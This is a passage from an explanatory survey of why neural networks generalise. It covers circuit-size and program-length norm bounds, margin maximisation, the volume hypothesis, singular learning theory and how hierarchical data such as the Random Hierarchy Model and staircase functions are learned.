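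Converting a circuit to a network and back can increase the number of gates from ε^(−γ) to ε^(−2γ). Minimising R therefore guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If a million gates are enough, the guarantee allows a trillion. The abstract's phrase "within a power of 2 of being optimal" means squared, not doubled. Jacot suspects that the gap matters mainly for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. For a chain of smooth functions, each with 10 inputs and two derivatives, the best exponent is about 5, and the network guarantees 6.5 rather than the 10 that squaring would give.

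The paper does not show that training minimises R. Weight decay penalises a different quantity, and Jacot leaves the behaviour of gradient descent to future work.

### Could training find the smallest circuit?

Finding small circuits is hard. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, given a function's complete table of outputs, whether a circuit with a given number of gates can compute the function. Jacot quotes a 2023 statement that no known algorithm "significantly improves over brute-force search". Hirahara, Ilango and Williams (2024) have since constructed circuits that solve the problem and are clearly smaller than exhaustive search would require, but still exponential in size. Nobody knows whether the problem is NP-complete. The version a learner faces, in which only some inputs have labels, is NP-hard under randomised reductions.

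Some other evidence of hardness relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so this evidence has lost its support. It includes Ilango's 2020 hardness result for partly labelled functions. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman's *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* describes extending that result to complete tables as an open problem. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues' *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* assumed a randomised version of the hypothesis for its results on circuits without NOT gates, and the new algorithms refute that version too.

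This doesn't make small circuits easy to find. The new algorithms take time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) for n variables, which is only slightly less than exponential. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), one family of such algorithms gives no speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many hardness results still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Results that depend on a logarithmic factor in the exponent do not carry over, so each result needs to be checked separately.

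Cryptography gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on either hypothesis. Suppose a training method could always find a fitting circuit no larger than the square of the smallest one. Given enough examples, by the counting argument for short descriptions, the circuit would predict new outputs well. The method could then predict the output of any cipher that has a small circuit, but modern ciphers are designed to make this infeasible. If they are secure, no practical training method minimises R on every dataset. At best, training does so on some kinds of data, and a complete explanation would have to identify them.

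### Program length instead of circuit size

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. The network's working memory grows by one position per round, and the network's computation determines when the loop ends. Such a network can compute anything a computer program can. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum.

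Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Musat proves that the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute the function, divided by δ², approaches

K / log₂ K

as K grows. (The same holds for other powers of the weights, if one divides by the same power of δ.) A non-zero weight contributes at least 1 to this total, so in the limit the norm simply counts non-zero weights of the smallest size.

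One half of the proof turns a network into a program. If a network has k non-zero weights, we can remove the neurons that have none, which leaves at most about k neurons per layer. A program can then list the weights, using about log₂ k bits per weight to state which neuron it comes from and a constant number of bits for everything else. This program is about k log₂ k bits long, so k can't be much smaller than K/log₂ K.

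The other half stores a program in the positions of a network's non-zero weights. There are 560 ways to place three non-zero weights in a four-by-four matrix, enough to store nine bits, or three per weight. With 1,000 non-zero weights in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, each weight stores about 11 bits. Two pointers, one for rows and one for columns, move through the matrix one entry per round and copy the program into working memory. A fixed set of additional weights then runs the program.

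For a program of a million bits, the limiting formula K/log₂ K gives about 50,000 weights, but a million bits is far from the limit. With the paper's matrix size, storing the program takes about 375,000 non-zero weights, and reading it takes about 28,000 more. A larger matrix would reduce the total to about 160,000, not counting the weights that run the program. Many of the weights in the reading mechanism have size 1. If δ is 0.01, each of these counts as much towards the weight norm as 10,000 of the smallest weights, and the reading mechanism contributes far more than the stored program.

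The theorem does distinguish true labels from random ones. A list of random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images contains about 166,000 bits, so by the limiting formula, a looped network needs at least roughly 9,600 of the smallest weights to memorise it. If the true labels follow a shorter rule, the network needs fewer weights to fit them. Musat also derives a bound on the error rate from the norm, in the same way as the earlier bound for descriptions fixed in advance.

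But the theorem covers only the smallest possible norm, and no algorithm can always find it. If one could, it could also estimate K for arbitrarily complex functions, which is impossible. Musat also looked for a matching result about typical weights, like the simplicity bias in small random networks, and found the opposite. Suppose we draw the weights of larger and larger looped networks independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks output anything, because their few non-zero weights almost never form a path to the output. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that training finds simple functions because they are common among random networks.

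A function can also have a short program but no small circuit. In a network without loops, each weight acts once per input, so few weights mean few operations, but a looped network can use the same weights millions of times. A looped transformer with a small norm can therefore compute a function whose short program runs for a very long time, even if every circuit for that function is huge.

### Which norm, and which network?

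Norm-based and circuit accounts are thus not always rivals. For some combinations of network and norm, a small norm provably means a simple function:

| Network | Norm | What the smallest norm measures | How closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, designed as a DNF formula | Sum of squares | Length of the shortest DNF formula | Exactly |
| Residual network | R (weights times worst-case influence) | Circuit size, for functions without jumps | Up to a square |
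| Looped transformer with fixed precision | Sum of squares or another power | Program length | Only as K grows without limit |

A typical language model or image network trained with weight decay fits no row of the table, because it usually has the residual connections of the second row but the norm of the third. The grokking experiments, in which weight decay often determines whether a network generalises, used networks of this kind. Their results are consistent with a link between norm and simplicity, but they don't test either theorem.

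The new measures also leave several earlier problems unsolved. R_lin is the same for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, so it still ignores how the signs of the weights combine. R sums a term for each layer, and each term includes the most that the later layers could magnify an error, which can be far more than they do in practice. Jacot's generalisation bound covers all functions of a given complexity at once, so Nagarajan and Kolter's objection to uniform convergence applies to it too. Jacot acknowledges that related bounds are very loose in practice and that nobody knows exactly why.

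Neither paper includes experiments. R_lin would be fairly easy to estimate in trained networks, so one could check whether it is lower after training on true labels than on random ones. It would be harder for R_lin to rank networks trained on the same data by their generalisation gap, a test that many earlier norms failed.

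## Does gradient descent itself select solutions that generalise?

Gradient descent is biased towards some of the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, even without weight decay. In a few simple settings, theory predicts a bias towards the same circuits that researchers have found in trained networks. But randomly drawn weights that happen to fit the training data often generalise too, so researchers disagree about how much gradient descent contributes to generalisation.

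### The drift towards a larger margin

Take a linear classifier with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and no added constant. It has to label the point (1, 0) "true" and the point (0, −2) "false", so any two positive weights will do. Training minimises the loss e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), which keeps falling as the weights grow, even after both labels are right. If the weights start at zero and move in tiny steps, then at time t

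w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t).

| Time | Loss | w₁ | w₂ | Distance from the boundary to the nearer point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 2 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 6.91 | 4.15 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.88 |

The point (0, −2) has the larger coordinate, so it influences the first steps more, and the boundary is initially close to (1, 0). Once the classifier labels (0, −2) correctly with high confidence, that point contributes little to the loss, and (1, 0) has more influence. As training continues, the ratio w₁/w₂ approaches 2, and the distance from each point to the boundary approaches 0.89. No other line through the origin that separates the points is as far from the nearer one.

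*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent approaches this maximum-margin solution on every linearly separable dataset, whatever the starting weights. The proof relies on the exponential tail of the loss. As the weights grow, the points nearest the boundary account for almost all the remaining loss, so they alone determine the final direction of the weights. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the margin's shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving the shortfall therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, as the last two rows of the table show. This slow improvement in the margin may be why continued training can improve a classifier that already fits all its training data.

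The theorem assumes a linear model, a small enough learning rate and a loss like cross-entropy. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, tends towards different solutions.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to deep networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᴸ. A ReLU network with L layers has this property if its neurons add no constants. Lyu and Li normalise the margin by dividing it by the L-th power of the weight norm. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. The weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, but it may not be a global or even a local maximum. For ReLU networks, the proof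 also assumes infinitely small steps.

In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin had reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and was still rising. Increasing the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. It then took larger changes to an image to alter the label the network gave it, for both training and test images.

Residual connections generally break the scaling rule, so the theorem doesn't cover most large modern networks. *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods, proposes testing its prediction that the normalised margin in the last hidden layer of these networks should keep growing after the training error reaches zero.

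A growing margin doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data, because the same theorems apply to a network that has fitted random labels. Margin can explain why networks trained on true labels generalise better only if true labels allow a larger margin than random ones.

### From the margin to a circuit

For modular addition, the maximum-margin solution is a version of the circuit that adds numbers as angles on a circle. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron has one set of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the candidate answers. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three sets.

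This sum is largest for neurons that use a single frequency. If each set has a total squared strength of 1, a neuron with one frequency scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, provided its phases line up. If it divides its strength equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.71, each product is 0.35, and the sum is 0.71. With four frequencies, the sum is 0.5.

The network as a whole must use every frequency, because its margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the earlier example modulo 7, all three frequencies together gave every wrong answer the same score. Leaving one out would make some wrong answers score closer to the right one.

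Morwani and colleagues confirmed the prediction in networks trained on addition modulo 71, where nearly all of each neuron's strength was in one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover, each neuron's leading frequency typically had about 90% of its strength. They also proved similar results for parity, where the neurons depend only on the relevant bits, and for some other groups. Bronstein and colleagues had already shown that the maximum-margin solutions for read-once DNF formulas have neurons that match the formula's ANDs, at least when the output weights are fixed.

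These results begin to explain why training should produce a particular circuit. But the proof for modular addition relies on an explicit penalty, shrinking towards zero, on a special norm that adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths. The proof also predicts that all frequencies appear, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of 56.

The more serious limitation is that the training set contains every pair of numbers, so a lookup table would be just as accurate. To explain grokking, one would have to show that the same circuit also has the largest margin on a subset of the pairs, such as 30%.

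### Would random weights do as well?

According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, so almost any training method that fits the data will produce a network that generalises. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, with random sampling. The networks learned to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones using 10,000 training images. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

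Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and counted how often each function appeared. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take too long, so they estimated how often random sampling would produce each function using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes random networks of infinite width. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. They found similar agreement with other optimisers and on clothing images, film reviews and radar data.

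The agreement is impressive, but it would be less surprising if both methods tended to misclassify the same images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so the error rate on each image largely determines how often each function appears. Two methods with similar error rates on each image would therefore produce similar lists of functions.

Researchers can also sample real networks directly, by drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues (2022) reported that such networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this result to badly chosen starting weights for the trained networks. With 16 training images of zeros and sevens, random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images, and networks trained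 from Chiang and colleagues' starting weights averaged 83.6%. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. Chiang and colleagues' starting weights were large, which made the outputs large, so training almost stopped as soon as the labels were right, before the margin could grow.

Peleg and Hein also found that making networks wider improved generalisation with SGD but not with random sampling, which suggests that the benefit comes from training. Extra depth harmed both about equally, which they attribute to the architecture. Their experiments used at most 32 training images, because sampling soon requires too much computation. A function that guesses at random fits 32 true/false labels about once in four billion attempts.

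Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 training images with a method from physics. The weights were restricted to 1 or −1, and a program moved from one network to another by flipping a few weights at a time, instead of drawing random networks until one fit the training data. The program avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once it has visited all combinations about equally, how strongly it avoids each one shows how many networks have that combination. The longest run took almost four weeks. The table shows the test accuracy of the smallest network, first for typical random weights that fit all the training data, then for gradient descent on the full training set.

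| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the dataset grows. They suggest this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used larger datasets and found that typical well-fitting networks often did as well as trained ones.

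The gap shrinks in percentage points with more data, partly because both methods have less room to improve. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With small-batch training, the gap grew between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. So it's unclear whether the trained networks' advantage would disappear with more data.

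The answer may also depend on the network's width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied how well a product of weight matrices can recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns determine all its entries. They prove that as the layers get wider, random sampling becomes no better than ignoring the measurements. In the linear case, this happens because the entries of a very wide random product are nearly independent, so knowing some of them barely helps to predict the others. By contrast, greater depth eventually makes random sampling perfect for linear networks with suitably normalised weights. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth they tested.

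### Typical and minimal solutions

Random solutions can generalise because a large network has many ways to imitate a small one. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, suppose that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels. Let p be the probability that a random large network computes the same function as the teacher. Sampling then takes at most about 1/p attempts on average, so in effect it chooses from a list of 1/p functions drawn up before anyone saw the data. By the same counting argument as for short descriptions, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples exceeds

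(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

For example, take a network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, where each weight has 16 possible values, including zero. If the teacher has three hidden neurons, the large network can copy the teacher's 2,352 input weights and three output weights, then set its other 997 output weights to zero, so that its remaining input weights don't matter. Only 3,352 of the 785,000 weights have to take particular values, so about 93,000 examples are enough to keep the error below 10%. A bound that counted every weight would require about 22 million.

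This connects the volume hypothesis to the circuit explanation, since a narrow teacher is a kind of small circuit. It is also consistent with Alexander and colleagues' result about width, because each extra hidden neuron adds another output weight that must be zero, so the guarantee eventually fails if the network grows while the dataset stays the same size.

Noisy labels are a harder test, because a network that fits them perfectly must also store the errors. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that fit such data perfectly, chosen either at random or for being the smallest. If a random 10% of labels are flipped, both kinds have an error of about 18% on new labels with the same noise, compared with a best possible error of 10%. Their error against the correct labels is about 10%. In general, if a share ε of labels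 is wrong, the error on noisy labels approaches 2ε(1 − ε).

The proof combines a teacher network with a second network that stores the flips. If 10% of 60,000 labels are flipped, storing the flips takes about 28,000 one-bit weights, plus smaller terms, which is close to the information-theoretic minimum. The networks need at least 16 layers, each wider than about N^(3/4) for N examples, so the theorem doesn't describe typical image classifiers. But it shows that choosing the smallest network isn't always best. The network constructed in *Deep lifts*, which corrects each wrong label only within a narrow interval, would make far fewer errors on new inputs.

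### Gradients that many examples share

In *Coherent Gradients* (2020), Chatterjee bases his theory of training on the fact that each update sums the changes that would reduce the loss on individual examples. Changes that help many examples reinforce one another, while those that help only one remain small.

Suppose 100 examples have the same label. One weight affects all of them, and each example also has its own private weight. If every example pushes both of its weights up by one unit, the shared weight moves 100 units and each private weight moves one. The shared weight helps classify new examples, so the network generalises. If the labels are random, about half the examples push the shared weight up and half push it down, so it hardly moves, and the network has to fit the examples mostly through their private weights.

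The theory predicts that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, and they usually do. Chatterjee tested the theory by limiting the influence of examples with unusually large gradients, which greatly reduced memorisation on MNIST with noisy labels.

Random labels pose a problem for the simple version. If each example had to be learned separately, training on random labels should be extremely slow, but Zhang and colleagues found that it took only a small constant factor longer. In *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (2020), Chatterjee and Zielinski measured the average number of examples that benefit from a step along one example's gradient. With random labels, this number rose well above one during training, although it stayed much lower than with real labels. So gradients can become aligned even when there is nothing to generalise. Alignment among training examples helps on new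 data only if the new examples share it, which again requires an assumption about the data.

### Solutions with many redundant weights

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains why some solutions take up more volume than others. Suppose two weights, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², 0.008% of the square of possible values has a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is (ab)², the share is 5.6%, about 700 times as large, because when one weight is close to zero the other can take any value. Solutions with this kind of freedom are called degenerate.

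The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume shrinks as the permitted loss falls. It is half the number of weights in an ordinary statistical model and can be much lower in a neural network. For large n, Bayesian learning from n examples favours solutions that minimise

n × (average training loss) + λ ln n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.1 higher than a complex one and a coefficient 10 lower. With 100 examples, the higher loss counts 10 against the simple solution and the lower coefficient counts 46 in its favour, so the theory favours the simple solution. With 1,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 69, so it favours the complex one. The theory therefore predicts that networks can move to more complex solutions as the amount of data grows. The theory would support the circuit explanation if small circuits leave many of a network's weights free, as in Buzaglo and colleagues'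 construction.

But the theory describes random sampling weighted by how well each network fits the data, and gradient descent may behave differently. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) avoided SGD in its experiments because SGD might favour certain parts of the solution set, in which case the theorem would not apply. The experiments instead drew the weights of deep linear networks at random until 1,000 networks had a training loss below 0.01. The test losses of these networks were consistent with a theoretical bound on how many examples are enough to generalise.

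Evidence from ordinary training is less direct. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient, which measures degeneracy, throughout the training of two small transformers (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2025). The coefficient changed at the same times as what the networks computed, but this doesn't show that degeneracy caused the changes in computation.

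### Flat minima and fixed features

Flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, often generalise better than sharp ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) connects this to the volume hypothesis, since a flat minimum lies in a large region of good weights. The main objection is that flatness depends on which weights are used to represent a function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant doesn't change the function, but can make the minimum much sharper. Pakman and colleagues describe the causal role of flatness as still debated.

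In extremely wide networks with suitable scaling, the features barely change during training, so the network behaves like a linear model. In this fixed-kernel limit, the effect of gradient descent can be calculated exactly. In Mingard and colleagues' MNIST experiment, this approximation had an average error of 1.69%, close to SGD's 1.88%, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's total probability. The main objection to this approximation is that real networks do learn features, such as the frequencies used for modular addition. Simon and colleagues list the contrast between fixed and changing features among the simplifying limits useful in current theory.

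### How the accounts compare

Most of these accounts could supply the selection step that the circuit explanation lacks. "Unclear" means that the account makes no firm general prediction.

| Account | Proposed cause | Random labels | Greater depth | More data | Relation to the circuit explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Training keeps raising the normalised margin | Fitted, but with a smaller margin | Changes which solution is preferred | The largest possible margin shrinks or stays the same | Supplies the selection step, with proofs for a few tasks |
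| Volume hypothesis | Most well-fitting weights generalise | Very few weights fit | Helps in linear matrix recovery; harmed small image networks | Random and trained networks should become more alike | Supplies the step if common functions have small circuits |
| Coherent gradients | Updates shared by many examples add up | Fitted more slowly, with weaker alignment | Unclear | Shared updates gain on private ones | Supplies the step if shared updates build reusable parts |
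| Singular learning theory | Degenerate solutions take up more volume | Fitting requires less degenerate solutions | Depends on how many weights become redundant | More complex solutions can win | Supplies the step if small circuits are degenerate |
| Flat minima | Training finds solutions that tolerate changes to the weights | Sharper minima | Unclear | Unclear | Compatible, but doesn't identify a circuit |
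| Fixed kernel | Training fits patterns that the initial features make easy | Slow to fit, because the labels contain many hard patterns | Changes the fixed features | Harder patterns become learnable | Competes, because no new features form |

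## Why can hierarchies of simple rules be learned from few examples?

Learning most functions of many inputs takes more examples than anyone could realistically collect. A function built from small parts takes far fewer, but only if training can find the parts. In the cases researchers understand best, training finds them one level at a time, because each level produces a detectable statistical pattern in the data.

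### The curse of dimensionality

If all we know about a function is that similar inputs have similar outputs, we need a training example close to a new input to predict its output. With P examples in d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only in proportion to P^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many examples. This is called the curse of dimensionality. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that ImageNet images effectively vary in about 50 dimensions, so halving the distance between neighbouring images would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many images.

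A function can avoid the curse of dimensionality without being hierarchical if it is extremely smooth or depends on only a few weighted sums of its inputs. Neither property explains why deep networks do better than shallow ones, because the smoothness required in 50 dimensions is unrealistic, and a network with one hidden layer can already exploit dependence on a few weighted sums.

### Trees of small parts

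A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if we can build it from parts that each take only a few inputs, and the number of parts grows no faster than a power of d. This definition comes from *Position*, a 2025 paper by Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues (not the research methods paper with the same short title).

For example, take eight inputs between 0 and 1, and combine them in pairs:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

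With eight inputs and ten grid points per input, a single lookup table has 10⁸ entries. Seven tables, one for each two-input part, have 100 entries each, or 700 in total. Errors add up over the three levels, so the small tables may need a grid three times finer, which brings the total to 6,300 entries, provided no part magnifies the errors in its inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the small tables have 102,300 entries in total at the original grid spacing, and the single table has 10¹⁰²⁴. Likewise, in the general theorem for d inputs and an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network that follows the tree needs about dε^(−2).

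Having fewer parameters also reduces the number of examples needed, at least in principle. If the 1,024 inputs are true/false and we know which inputs each part reads, each of the 1,023 parts takes four bits to describe, so the whole tree takes 4,092 bits. By the earlier bound for descriptions fixed in advance, with 95% probability, any such tree that fits 28,400 random examples has an error rate below 10%. That many examples therefore contain enough information, and the difficulty is finding a tree that fits them.

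Poggio (2026) makes the broadest version of the argument in *A Perspective*. Any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because one can unfold the computation into a polynomial-size circuit whose gates each read a few inputs. Poggio argues that this explains why deep networks can represent useful functions, why training finds those functions and why the networks generalise.

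The argument explains representation but is too general to explain the other two. Lookup tables of randomly labelled images are also compositionally sparse, as are secure ciphers, which no practical training method can learn. Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity alone doesn't make a function learnable, citing a 1986 cryptographic result by Goldreich and others.

Learning is much easier if the data include intermediate results. If each example listed the outputs of all seven parts, a learner could fit each part separately. Poggio suggests that predicting text one token at a time provides some of this information. Ordinary image labels give only the final output, so the learner has to infer the intermediate ones.

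### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues studied this problem with artificial data whose hidden structure they knew. In their Random Hierarchy Model, each example starts as a class label. A rule replaces the label with a short string of high-level features, further rules replace each feature with a string of lower-level features, and so on. Every feature has m possible replacements, called synonyms, and each replacement belongs to only one feature. The researchers draw the rules at random once, then keep them fixed. They train the network on only the final strings and their labels, without the intermediate features.

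Here is a small instance with two levels and m = 2:

- cat → pq or qr
- dog → qp or rr
- p → ab or ca
- q → bb or ac
- r → ba or cc

A cat might become pq and then abac. There are 16 possible strings, eight per class. Counting how often each first pair occurs in each class gives:

| First pair | Cats | Dogs | Share of cats | Hidden feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 0 | 100% | p |
| ca | 2 | 0 | 100% | p |
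| bb | 2 | 2 | 50% | q |
| ac | 2 | 2 | 50% | q |
| ba | 0 | 2 | 0% | r |
| cc | 0 | 2 | 0% | r |

Synonyms have the same share of cats, so a learner can group them without knowing that p, q and r exist. Counting the second pairs gives the same groups. Once the learner replaces each pair with its group, it has only four two-symbol strings left to learn. If cabb was missing from the training data, the learner can still label it correctly, because cabb reduces to the same two symbols as abac.

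In a larger instance, with eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms per feature and three levels of pairs, the learner has to estimate these shares from a small sample of the 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. From a given class, there are 8³ = 512 ways to reach a pair at a given position, spread over 64 possible pairs, so about eight ways per pair. Because the rules are random, this number varies between pairs by about √8, or 35% of its average, and this variation is the signal. With P training examples, each combination of class and pair occurs about P/512 times, and chance makes that count vary by about its square root. This noise falls to 35% of the average count, the same relative size as the signal, when P = 4,096, which is about 0.02% of all inputs.

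In general, the signal becomes detectable at about

number of classes × mᴸ

examples, where L is the number of levels. Deep convolutional networks learned the task at about this sample size, reducing their test error to a tenth of that from guessing. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of all possible inputs, even to get the error down to 70% of the guessing level. (The shallow networks were tested only on hierarchies with two levels.) Deep networks whose features barely changed during training failed as well, so depth helps only if the network learns features.

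To see how the deep networks succeeded, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activity changed. The second layer stopped responding to these swaps at the same sample size at which test error fell. The researchers then changed the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class. The labels still came from a tree of small rules, but the deep networks did little better than guessing, even when trained on over 90% of all inputs. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls this version the Homogeneous Features Model, which becomes parity when there are two symbols and two synonyms.

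This is good evidence that the networks relied on correlations between the label and small parts of the input. It also fits the random-label experiment, since shuffling the labels leaves any hierarchy in the images intact but destroys these correlations.

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such data from about mᴸ examples, apart from smaller factors. Each layer learns to predict the label from one small patch, and its outputs approximate the shares in the table above. The next layer uses these outputs in place of the hidden features. The proof requires that lower-level parts correlate with the label, that a layer fitting this signal doesn't overfit to the higher levels, and that the resulting features are distinct enough to reuse. But they trained the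 layers one at a time and built the network to match the tree, which nobody can do for photographs. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples for this model is still a conjecture.

### From fixed trees to language and diffusion

Sentences can have different trees, so *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) mixes rules that produce two symbols with rules that produce three. With three levels of rules, a sentence has between 8 and 27 symbols, and the network has to infer which neighbouring symbols belong together. Deep networks can still learn to do this from local statistics.

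The hierarchy can also be learned without labels. In the small example, ab and ca at the start of a string are both always followed by bb or ac. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) uses such shared contexts to group synonyms, gives each group a new symbol, and repeats the procedure one level up. The paper proves that this recovers the hierarchy.

Similar results exist for diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that the number of examples a diffusion model needs to learn such a grammar grows only as a power of the input's length. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) uses the Random Hierarchy Model to study the effect of repeatedly adding and removing noise. It uses a mathematically optimal denoiser instead of a trained network, so its results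 are more about hierarchical data than about learning.

### Climbing a staircase

Staircase functions show the same effect without random rules. Write each true/false input as +1 or −1. The product of several inputs is then their parity, because it is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared the single product

x₁x₂x₃…x₁₀

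with the staircase

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃…x₁₀.

Of the 30 inputs, 20 were irrelevant. The same five-layer residual network, with the same training settings, learned the staircase almost perfectly but learned nothing useful about the single product.

Knowing nine of the ten inputs doesn't help to predict their product, because the tenth is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Finding those nine therefore doesn't lower a network's error. In the staircase, x₁ by itself is correlated with the output, so the network learns it first. It can then build x₁x₂ by multiplying x₁ by one more input, and repeat this step until it reaches the last term. When researchers tracked each term during training, they found that the network learned them in this order.

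The single product takes 36 gates. The obvious circuit for the staircase contains those gates plus others to add up the terms, so gradient descent learned the function with the larger circuit but not the one with the smaller circuit.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn, in polynomial time, any staircase function with a manageable number of terms. Their network has sparse random connections and neurons that square their input, and it is trained one layer at a time. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) later gave sharper conditions for a more ordinary kind of network, a very wide one with a single hidden layer. Such a network can learn a function that depends on a few of d inputs from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. Apart from rare exceptions, this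 condition is also sufficient.

If some term has to add several inputs at once, training takes longer. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call the largest number of inputs added at once the leap, using the order of terms that makes it smallest. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as d^(leap − 1), or as d if the leap is 1. For d = 100, ignoring constants, this gives:

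| Function | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

So adding one intermediate term makes the same four-way product about 10,000 times faster to learn. The researchers proved a version of the conjecture for inputs drawn from a bell curve, under technical assumptions about training. Methods with fixed features can't use the intermediate terms, so they need on the order of d⁴, or 100 million, examples for each of the three functions.

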